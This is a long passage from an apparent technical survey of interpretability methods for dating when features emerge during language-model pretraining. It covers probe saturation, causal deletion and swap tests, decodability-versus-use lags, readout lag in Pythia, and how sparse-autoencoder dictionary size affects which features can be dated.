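The moral-word probe's accuracy was 0.942 by step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000, so it barely changed for almost 90% of the period studied. Accuracy saturates once a linear boundary separates nearly all the test examples, and after that it can't reflect further changes in the representation. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped learning.

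Reblitz-Richardson's proposed remedy is to measure how much noise a trained probe can tolerate. He adds random Gaussian noise to the test hidden states at increasing levels $\sigma$, and defines the critical noise of layer $\ell$ as the smallest level that brings accuracy below 0.6:

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : A(f_\ell,\; h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

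Here $f_\ell$ is the probe for that layer. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile, perhaps because the two classes lie close together or because few directions encode the distinction. Averaged over layers, critical noise for the moral words fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 by step 36,000. Late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones.

Most of this was an effect of scale. The typical size of the entries in OLMo-2's hidden states grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so the same amount of noise disturbs an early layer much more. Reblitz-Richardson found the problem himself and repeated the test after rescaling every layer at every checkpoint to the same typical size. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2, and critical noise no longer declined over training, going from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same steps.

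He recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers and says the raw measure remains valid for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. His own results make the second claim doubtful. If rescaling each checkpoint removes a fourfold decline, the size of the hidden states must have changed during training as well as across layers. A raw curve over checkpoints would then mix that change with any change in the feature. The change in size might also affect the onset dates, because he trained every probe for 50 passes over the data, and a classifier may need more passes to fit smaller inputs. He doesn't report onsets for rescaled hidden states.

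In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the noise measure appears to detect a difference that probe accuracy misses. Starting from the step-1,000 checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model on fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended between 0.740 and 0.750 for all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, 1.75 for the fables and 1.87 for Darwin. The 95% interval for the difference between the fables and the statements, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero.

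## Information that can be decoded before the model uses it

A probe can show when during pretraining a feature becomes decodable, but the model may start to use it later, or never. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a property of the input can stay readable in layers that don't use it.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes on a language model decoded its conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8. Changing the hidden state there did not affect the model's output, and the same kind of change affected it only from around layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations. It compared layers of a trained model, but the same gap between when information can be decoded and when the model uses it could exist across training time.

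### Testing for use

The simplest test for use is to delete a direction from a hidden state while the model runs and see whether the output changes. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w,$$

which has no component along $w$.

Another option is to swap activations between two inputs. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built 29 sets of sentence pairs for this purpose. One pair is "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They run the model on the first sentence (the base) and, at one word and one layer, replace the component along a direction $a$ with its value from the second sentence (the source):

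$$h_{\text{base}} + (a \cdot h_{\text{source}} - a \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,a.$$

If the model now favors "are", it takes grammatical number from that direction at that place.

Researchers can take the direction $a$ from a probe or learn it from the intervention itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) freezes the model and adjusts $a$ until the swap makes the other sentence's next word as probable as possible. On Pythia-1B, the average effect, measured as the log of the change in the odds between the two words, was 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for probe directions and 0.03 for random ones. Much of the DAS advantage comes from its flexibility. Arora and colleagues repeated the test with the unrelated target words "dog" and "give" and subtracted the resulting effect from the original one, which left 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. DAS also found an effect in a newly initialized network, so a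 threshold on its raw score could imply that a model used a feature before training began.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard removal test for linguistic properties in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

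Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see them.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
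| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing achieves, yet deleting this information did no damage. Deleting part-of-speech information did serious damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, although six properties are too few to conclude much from this. The dependency result is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting about that many at random did nearly as much damage.

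Evidence that BERT uses phrase boundaries also depends on which layer is tested and whether the words are masked. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's own training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Deleting them from the middle layers did more harm than deleting them elsewhere, so BERT may have finished using them before the final layer. Deleting a property also affected some kinds of words more than others. With masked words, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

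### Brackets and attention

In natural language, it is hard to know which variables a model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. The same structure can also be described by depth, the number of open brackets, and by distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree.

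Depth, distance and the top of the stack could all be decoded. Probe predictions correlated at 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance, and a probe for the top of the stack made no errors. In the second layer, each closing bracket directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that attention link lowered accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Deleting the depth direction from the hidden states had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Deleting two distance directions also had no effect, although deleting two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197.

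Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the attention link far more than on the depth and distance directions. Their evidence is convincing for the attention link but weaker for depth and distance, because deleting the top of the stack in the same way also had a much smaller effect than 0.967. The model needs the top of the stack to choose the right closing bracket, so a small effect from this test doesn't show that the model ignores a variable. Part of the reason may be that the probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention step that finds the matching bracket.

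Attention depends on query and key vectors, which the model computes from the hidden states. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from these vectors, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This also suggests that the supposedly unused directions help determine where the model attends. However, the test had no random-direction control, and removing 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions may do harm by itself.

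### When a null result doesn't show disuse

Deleting a probe's direction may leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a hidden state stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model was using the second copy, its output doesn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never needed $y$.

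Jiang checked for this by fitting a new probe after each deletion. He trained small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, a newer recurrent design, on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, composing permutations of three items, and counting bracket depth. After he deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

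He then repeated the deletion until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the first two tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. So deleting one direction had left behind information that the models needed. Only one run gave convincing evidence that the model did not need the deleted information. In that run, after 23 deletions, a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, and the model still solved the task.

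On bracket depth, the transformers lost 83% of their above-chance accuracy after 32 deletions, compared with 4% when the deleted directions were random. This doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues, because Jiang trained his models to output depth, while theirs had to output the next bracket. But it shows that deleting only a few directions is too weak a test to settle the question. A full test is also difficult on models of realistic size. In fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba models, deleting up to 256 directions reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The test may also vary in strength across checkpoints if the model spreads a feature over more directions as it trains.

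Training a probe can also produce a poor direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found a direction there that changes the model's answers, so if a probe's direction fails to change them, the probe is at fault. The paper reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that fail in this way.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes features that help to predict later tokens rather than the next one. Checking only the next token could make these features wrongly appear unused.

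A model can also use a feature that a linear probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that counted objects in images. Swapping the hidden states of object patches in the middle layers changed the model's count, even though linear probes could barely decode the count from those states. A feature could therefore come into use before a linear probe detects it.

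### The gap during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure, over training, the gap between when information can be decoded and when the model uses it. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe to predict the answer to a prompt, then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured the change in the model's answer score. The control was random directions of the same length. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint onward at every model size. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It was harmful in four, all at early checkpoints, and helpful in one.

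Xun concludes that models can represent information long before it influences their answers. The probe result shows that the information was available by step 1,000, but not when it first appeared or whether an untrained network would already have provided it. The steering result is less informative. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.909, so the relevant information was probably reaching its output, yet adding the probe's direction had no effect. This suggests the intervention missed the direction the model uses, as in Jiang's example. Xun reports that larger additions didn't help, but they all used the same direction. Because the test rarely detects use even in fully trained models, it can't establish when use began. Xun preregistered the study, and the results for both main hypotheses, about how onset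 changes with model size and training time, were indeterminate.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence from ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The prompts list four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and then ask about one of them. Zhou found that finished models represent the question by the position of the relevant fact in the list, not by the name it mentions. To test which one a checkpoint represents, Zhou measured how the hidden state changes when the question switches from one person to another, then reversed the order of their facts and measured the change again. The cosine between the two changes is near 1 if the state represents names, because the change stays the same, and near −1 if it represents positions, because the change reverses.

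Zhou also averaged these changes over many prompts and added the average to the hidden state in prompts with new names and foods. If the model uses the position, it should answer with the fact at the new position. As an upper limit, he gave the model the hidden state it produces when asked about that fact.

| Training tokens | Cosine after reversal | Variance explained by position | Correct answers, no edit (%) | Edited to new fact (%) | Random edit (%) | Own state for other question (%) |
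|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 17 billion | 0.25 | 0.29 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 42 billion | −0.61 | 0.52 | 50.0 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 31.5 |
| 210 billion | −0.74 | 0.74 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 9.3 | 56.8 |
| 3.9 trillion | −0.59 | 0.66 | 89.2 | 14.6 | 2.5 | 24.3 |

At 17 billion tokens, position already explained 29% of the variation between questions. But the model was still guessing among the four facts, and Zhou's edit worked no better than a random one. By 42 billion tokens, Zhou's edit worked clearly better than the random one. Jiang's objection is less of a problem here because the last column doesn't depend on a probe finding the right direction. Even the model's own state for the other question had no effect at 17 billion tokens.

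These results put the first sign of position between 5 and 17 billion tokens and its first use between 17 and 42 billion, a lag of less than 37 billion tokens, but the two measurements come from different layers. The 29% is from layer 11, where position explained the most, and Zhou made the edits at layer 16, where the cosine was still positive at 17 billion tokens. Within layer 16, the reversal and the first effective edits both appear between 17 and 42 billion tokens, so the lag there could be zero. Using one layer is also a problem at late checkpoints. The edit worked less well at 3.9 trillion tokens than at 210 billion because the layers where it works had moved.

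*CausalGym* applied its swaps to checkpoints of Pythia-1B to find when the model starts to use two syntactic features. One was the negation that allows the word "any", as in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", where "The athlete" would call for "some". At step 1,000, swaps had an effect at the word that differs ("No" or "The") and at the main verb "landed", where the model makes its prediction. By step 2,000 they also had an effect at "has", and by step 3,000 at "that". The model seems to have first carried the information directly to the verb, and later to have also passed it through the words in between.

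The other feature was the gap left by a question word. After "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the sentence should end, but with "that" instead of "who" it needs an object such as "him". The swaps had an effect by step 2,000, but the main verb became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000, so the date a feature is first used can depend on which version of the mechanism counts. These dates are also based on the raw size of the effect, which for DAS is above zero even before training. Arora and colleagues didn't date when a probe could first decode either feature, so their results don't give the lag between decoding and use.

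### When the lag changes the order

Let $d_f$ be the step at which feature $f$ becomes decodable, and $L_f$ the lag before the model uses it, so that use begins at $d_f + L_f$. If A becomes decodable before B, the model also uses A first only if

$$d_B - d_A > L_A - L_B.$$

This is the earlier condition on measurement errors with lags in place of errors, so equal lags again cancel out. The order reverses when A's lag is longer than B's by more than the gap between their probe dates. In this invented example, the probe dates stay the same and only A's lag changes:

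| | A decodable | A's lag | A used | B decodable | B's lag | B used | First used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order survives | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | A |
| Order reverses | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | B |

The probe dates are 5,000 steps apart in both cases, but the lags differ by 2,000 steps in the first and 6,000 in the second.

The features that probes find first may have longer lags, because probes can decode many token-level properties from an untrained network, before its output depends on them in any meaningful way. For such a property, $d_A$ is close to zero and the lag is nearly the whole time until use, so its early probe date is little evidence of when the model started to use it. However, *Encoded Early, Used Late* proposes that the gap across layers is larger for attributes the model has to infer than for those stated outright.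 If that also held across training, semantic features would tend to have the longer lags and the usual order would still hold. Nobody seems to have tested this.

In Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-2 1B study, the probe dates for sentiment and syntax were 4,000 steps apart, or about 8.4 billion tokens. Zhou's results for a larger OLMo-2 model allow a lag of up to 37 billion tokens for a single feature, so the lags for sentiment and syntax could easily differ by more than 8.4 billion tokens.

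No published study appears to have measured the lag for token-level, syntactic and semantic features together. Xun's tasks differ in how the prompts interfere with the answer, Arora and colleagues dated only syntax, and Zhou followed one kind of contextual information. A study of all three would need to date when each feature becomes decodable and when the model starts using it, at the same closely spaced checkpoints. It would also need to train new probes after each deletion and include matched random deletions. The measured lags would still depend partly on how much data the probes have, and they would include any delay in the readout, because all of these tests detect use through the model's output.

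## Why dates read from a model's outputs can come too late

Dating features by behavior avoids the trouble with probes. If a model reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject, it has the information and uses it, and nobody needs to train a classifier or pick a direction to delete. But outputs also depend on the readout, which starts from random weights like the rest of the network. If a model fails an output test early in training, its hidden states may lack the information, or its readout may not yet be able to express it.

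### How a token's score changes

The score that the readout gives a token is called its logit. If $h$ is the last hidden state and $w_v$ is the readout's row of weights for token $v$, the logit is $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. Suppose that between two checkpoints the hidden state for the same prompt changes by $\Delta h$ and the row by $\Delta w_v$. The new logit is $(h+\Delta h)\cdot(w_v+\Delta w_v)$. Multiplying this out and subtracting the old logit leaves

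$$\Delta \ell_v = \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot w_v}_{\text{hidden-state term}} + \underbrace{h \cdot \Delta w_v}_{\text{readout term}} + \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot \Delta w_v}_{\text{cross term}}.$$

The hidden-state term is the change in output with the readout frozen, and the readout term is the change with the hidden state frozen. The cross term appears only when both change. Recording only outputs gives the sum of the three terms, which isn't enough to separate them.

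A choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their logits, called the margin. For "are" against "is", the margin is $h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. The margin therefore depends only on the hidden state's component along the difference between the two rows, while a probe can use any direction.

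An invented example in two dimensions shows what can happen. Let every prompt with a plural subject have the hidden state $(1, 1)$ and every prompt with a singular subject have $(-1, 1)$. The first coordinate gives the subject's number perfectly, so a linear probe scores 100%. Suppose that early in training the readout has learned only that "is" is the more common word, so that $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}} = (0, -0.5)$. This difference is orthogonal to the direction that separates the classes. The hidden states then stay fixed while the readout learns:

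| $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ | Margin, plural | Margin, singular | Correct choices | Average margin for the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.5) | −0.2 | −0.8 | 50% | 0.3 |
| (0.6, −0.5) | 0.1 | −1.1 | 100% | 0.6 |

A probe could decode the subject's number all along, but accuracy on the output test jumps from chance to perfect at the last stage. The readout term accounts for the whole jump.

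The same jump could occur with a fixed readout if the hidden states rotated until subject number lay along the difference between the two rows. The hidden-state term would then account for the whole jump, even though subject number was decodable throughout. So a late output date doesn't always come from a slow readout, and a large hidden-state term doesn't mean the model has only just acquired the information.

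### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in real models. Their main test has 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the verb should be "are". The noun nearest the verb is always singular, so it gives no clue to the subject's number. At each of 32 Pythia checkpoints, they used the final hidden state at the last word to measure availability and native expression. Availability is the accuracy of a linear probe for subject number, tested on nouns that were not in its training set. Native expression is the share of prompts on which the checkpoint's own readout gives the correct verb the higher logit.

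They also swapped readouts. A swap keeps the hidden state from checkpoint $t$ and decodes it with the readout from checkpoint $s$:

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \big(w^{(s)}_{\text{correct}} - w^{(s)}_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

For each set of hidden states, they tried the readouts of all the other intermediate checkpoints and reported the best score. Because they chose the readout after seeing the scores, the reported score is an upper limit on what any one of those readouts can achieve.

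In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to its ceiling by step 512, while the model's own readout and the best swapped one were still at chance. Probes trained on the words of the prompt, or on random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance too. A second analysis covered more tasks with a simpler probe, and chose the best swapped readout on one half of the items and scored it on the other. These are its results for tasks on which the probe started near 50%:

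| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best swapped readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, agreement with more nouns and verbs | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 6.9B, reflexive pronouns | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1B, simple agreement | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
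| 1B, agreement with more nouns and verbs | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1B, agreement after a relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

By step 512, subject number had reached the last layer at the word where the model has to predict the verb. This is good evidence that output dates for agreement come later than probe dates, but weaker evidence that the readout causes the delay. If an immature readout were the only obstacle, a more mature one should have picked the right verb from the step-512 hidden states, but none of the intermediate readouts could. The hidden states probably also had to change so that subject number lay along a direction the readout could use.

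The length of the delay is also uncertain, because Pythia has no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and native expression of simple agreement had already risen by step 1,000. The delay could be a few steps or several hundred.

The lag also differed between features, which matters more for an order of emergence. On reflexive pronouns, where the model must choose between words like "herself" and "himself", the probe and the outputs improved together. At step 512 in the 6.9B model, agreement was therefore clearly ahead of reflexives in the probe results. The outputs were at chance on both at that step, and by step 2,000 the larger agreement set and the reflexives were level at 0.90, so the outputs at these two steps don't show the order that the probes found. The comparison is slightly inexact because the reflexive probe predicted only gender, while the output test also covered number.

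Some gaps between probe and output accuracy remained at the end of training. The 6.9B model chose the right verb after one kind of relative clause only 75% of the time, while the probe scored 100%. Under an output rule with an 80% threshold, the model would count as never having learned this. On number comparisons such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the final probes scored at least 0.99 and the outputs between 0.45 and 0.63, but the probes had already scored 0.86 to 0.89 at step 0. A probe can learn roughly how large each number is from its token, because the same numbers appear in the training and test pairs. The number tasks therefore show that the model fails to express a comparison, but they are not evidence that its hidden states encode one.

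*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports a similar gap in small transformers trained on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and multiplication. At the last checkpoint before a model's accuracy settled at 50% or more, a linear probe on its final hidden states predicted the correct output tokens 70–99% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the model had to get the whole answer right and the probe only single tokens. In the smallest model, the multiplication probe scored 76% per token. If errors were independent, that would produce a correct three-digit answer 44% of the time, the same as the model's accuracy. A real gap remains for copying, where 81% per token would give five correct tokens in a row about 35% of the time, but the model never got all five right.

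### Decoding early hidden states with other readouts

Agreement is a single contrast between pairs of verbs. He et al. also swapped readouts on ordinary next-token prediction, using about 173,000 predictions from Wikipedia text in nine languages. Later readouts did help on this task. Decoding the step-256 hidden states of Pythia-1B with the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, so the probability of the correct token rose about 4.5-fold on geometric average. For step-512 hidden states, the same readout lowered the loss by 0.15 nats, raising that probability by about 16%. Each comparison used identical hidden states, so these gains come entirely from the readout.

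Most of the first gain comes from languages that Pythia rarely saw. English made up about 97% of its training text but only 2.3% of the test predictions. On English alone, the step-512 readout worked best for the step-256 hidden states, and it lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats. The step-1,000 readout raised the English loss by 0.73 nats. For step-512 hidden states, the best gain on English was 0.06 nats, and from step 1,000 onward no swap reliably improved predictions. Studies of emergence order mostly use English, and for English text as a whole the readout's lag appears small and brief. The lag could still be larger for particular contrasts, such as one between two verbs, because an average over all tokens would barely reflect it.

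Using the final checkpoint's readout to measure every earlier checkpoint seems to work on the simple agreement prompts, but the gain depends on that readout's particular coordinates. The final readout raised accuracy on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues rotated it to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible (orthogonal Procrustes alignment), accuracy fell to 0.566. A rotation preserves the angles and distances between the readout's rows, so the gain didn't come from a better arrangement of words relative to one another. In a check on mostly English and Russian text, by contrast, the same readouts gave the lowest next-token loss for steps 256 and 512 before and after alignment.

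Every swap has a related problem. Just before the readout, a normalization layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and its bias while halving the matching column of the readout leaves every logit unchanged, but changes the result of combining this hidden state with another checkpoint's readout. The three terms of the decomposition are exact for the weights as saved, but a model with identical outputs could divide the same change differently among them.

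A single readout can also be faulty. The readout in the released Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000 gave a loss of 5.55 nats on hidden states from step 47,000, while the readouts from steps 102,000 and 130,000 gave 2.50 and 2.95. Using the faulty readout for every checkpoint would badly distort the dates.

### When the readout takes shape

To find when the readout itself changes most, He and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints and combined six measures of how much its latents changed between consecutive checkpoints. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 Pythia dictionaries put the peak in this window, although some other findings changed with the dictionary's settings. When the researchers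 shifted each of the six measures in time independently, peaks this strong were rare in the Pythia models ($p$ = 0.005 for the two smaller ones and 0.04 for the largest). In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1 to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but the peak did not stand out from those in the shifted versions ($p$ = 0.12).

A test without the dictionary gave consistent timing. For this test, He and colleagues trained probes directly on the readout's rows to recognize 35 broad word categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 0.50 at initialization to 0.87 at the end of training, and 33 of the 35 categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. An output test of word meaning during this period would therefore depend on a readout that is still acquiring word meanings itself.

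The vocabulary vectors keep developing after that. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares distances between word vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human similarity ratings and grammatical categories. In Pythia, the match with one set of similarity ratings approached its final level within 10,000 steps, and the match with parts of speech peaked at roughly 15% of training. The paper's main results concern the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, but it also reports similar semantic development in the readout.

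Papadimitriou and Prince also found that frequent words settle sooner. Of the thousand most common words, only the top hundred lost all trace of their random starting arrangement by the end of training. Function words such as "the" settled before words such as "cat", but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to word type or frequency, because function words are also more frequent.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

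Swaps recombine parts of already-trained models. To test causation, He and colleagues pretrained small Pythia-style models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which scales its weight updates. The rates were a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate and four times the normal rate.

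A faster readout developed earlier. Its dictionary features peaked at a median step of 128 in the slow run, 64 in the normal run and 32 in the fast one. To measure the gap between the information available in the model and what it expressed, He and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own top prediction. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest in the slow run and smallest in the fast one. It closed by step 2,048 in the slow run and by step 1,024 in the others. In the slow run, decoding step-256 hidden states with the step-512 readout instead of their own lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fast run, each checkpoint's own readout gave the lowest loss.

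At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 below the slow run's, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing outputs early in training would have suggested a large difference between models that ended up predicting about equally well.

These dates of expression differ between the runs, but they partly reflect an optimizer setting, not just when the hidden states acquired the information. The setting's effect on the hidden states is harder to isolate, because they are trained through the readout and so develop differently in each run.

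The experiment is also small, with one training run per setting. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Frequency class is a very coarse property, and nobody has yet shown that changing the readout's learning rate reverses the order in which two linguistic features emerge.

### Word prediction, minimal pairs and the logit lens

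Orders based on word prediction depend directly on the readout. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) dated when four types of language model learned 611 words from a questionnaire on children's vocabulary. For each word, they averaged its surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w)$, over all its occurrences, fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages over training, and took the step at which the curve crossed a cutoff. The probability $P(w)$ comes from the logits, so the date depends on how quickly the readout learns that word's row. Each training example pulls the correct token's row toward the current hidden state and pushes the other rows away. A rare word is seldom the correct token, so it could get a late date even if the hidden states already distinguished the contexts where it belongs. The same effect may have contributed to the order that Chiang and colleagues found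 in ALBERT's outputs, from function words to proper nouns, but neither study isolates the readout's effect.

Minimal pairs remove some of this problem, because adding the same vector to every row of the readout changes all logits for a given hidden state equally and leaves the comparison the same. They don't remove differences between the rows for "are" and "is", which caused the trouble in the two-dimensional example. A test with two candidate words is also weak evidence of what the model would write. On the relative-clause prompts where Pythia-6.9B ranked the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, the right verb was never its most likely next word. The agreement gaps that He and colleagues measured come from such two-word contrasts, so they date a preference between two words. The model could begin using the same grammar in open-ended text later.

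The logit lens extends output tests to the middle of the network by applying the model's readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens is systematically biased toward some vocabulary items until the last layers. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, reduces the mismatch between layers by learning a correction for each one, but its predictions still pass through the checkpoint's own readout.

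Comparing layers within one checkpoint holds the readout fixed. Comparing checkpoints doesn't, and several recent studies do both. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed a multilingual model as it moved from copying a word to translating it. At each layer $L$, they computed

$$m_L = \log p_L(w_{\text{translation}}) - \log p_L(w_{\text{copy}}).$$

At any one checkpoint, a rise in this margin from one layer to the next reflects a change in the hidden state. But if the rise grows over training, the layer may have become better at translating, or the readout may have become better at separating the two words. *OpenSeal* (2026) used the lens to compare two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task and found that one shifted from English to Chinese gradually, while the other shifted earlier and more abruptly. Their readouts may have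 developed at different speeds, so the lens alone can't show that this difference comes from the layers. Swapping readouts within each model would help to check this.

Continuous scores have the same problem, although they avoid the jump that occurs when a margin crosses zero and usually give earlier dates. In Billa's algorithmic tasks, log-probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. But a log-probability still depends on $h \cdot w_v$, so it contains the readout and cross terms. In the two-dimensional example, the average margin rose smoothly from 0 to 0.6 while the hidden states didn't change. Log-probability also depends on the scale of the readout, unlike two-word accuracy. Multiplying the whole readout by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not the choice between any two words.

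This lag matters more when the reported dates are close together. In Pythia, the lag on simple agreement was over by step 2,000, so it could hide or reverse an order within the first 2,000 or so steps but could hardly explain one that spans tens of thousands. Features like agreement after a relative clause are an exception, because their gap lasts to the end of training and can delay an output date indefinitely.

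## How dictionary size changes which features can be dated

Sparse autoencoders need no labels and don't depend on the readout, so they avoid two of the problems described so far. But a feature can be dated only if the dictionary has a latent for it. Whether it does depends on the number of latents, the text used to train the dictionary and the random seed, as well as the model.

### What the training objective rewards

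In the notation used earlier, a standard SAE minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(h)\Big], \qquad a_i(h) \ge 0,\quad \|d_i\| = 1.$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the hidden state. The second penalizes the total activation, which keeps most latents at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each hidden state.

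A simple calculation shows which features deserve a latent under this objective. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length $s$ to the hidden state, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the error is $s^2$ each time the feature appears. A latent in the right direction with activation $a$ replaces that with a cost of $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

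$$p\,\big(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2 \approx p\,s^2 \quad \text{when } \lambda \text{ is small compared with } s.$$

A limited number of latents is best used on the features for which a latent reduces the loss most. A feature that is a hundred times rarer than another has to be ten times as strong for its latent to reduce the loss by the same amount. A larger dictionary has room for features whose latents reduce the loss less.

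Real features overlap, however, and a larger dictionary doesn't simply add the next feature on the list.

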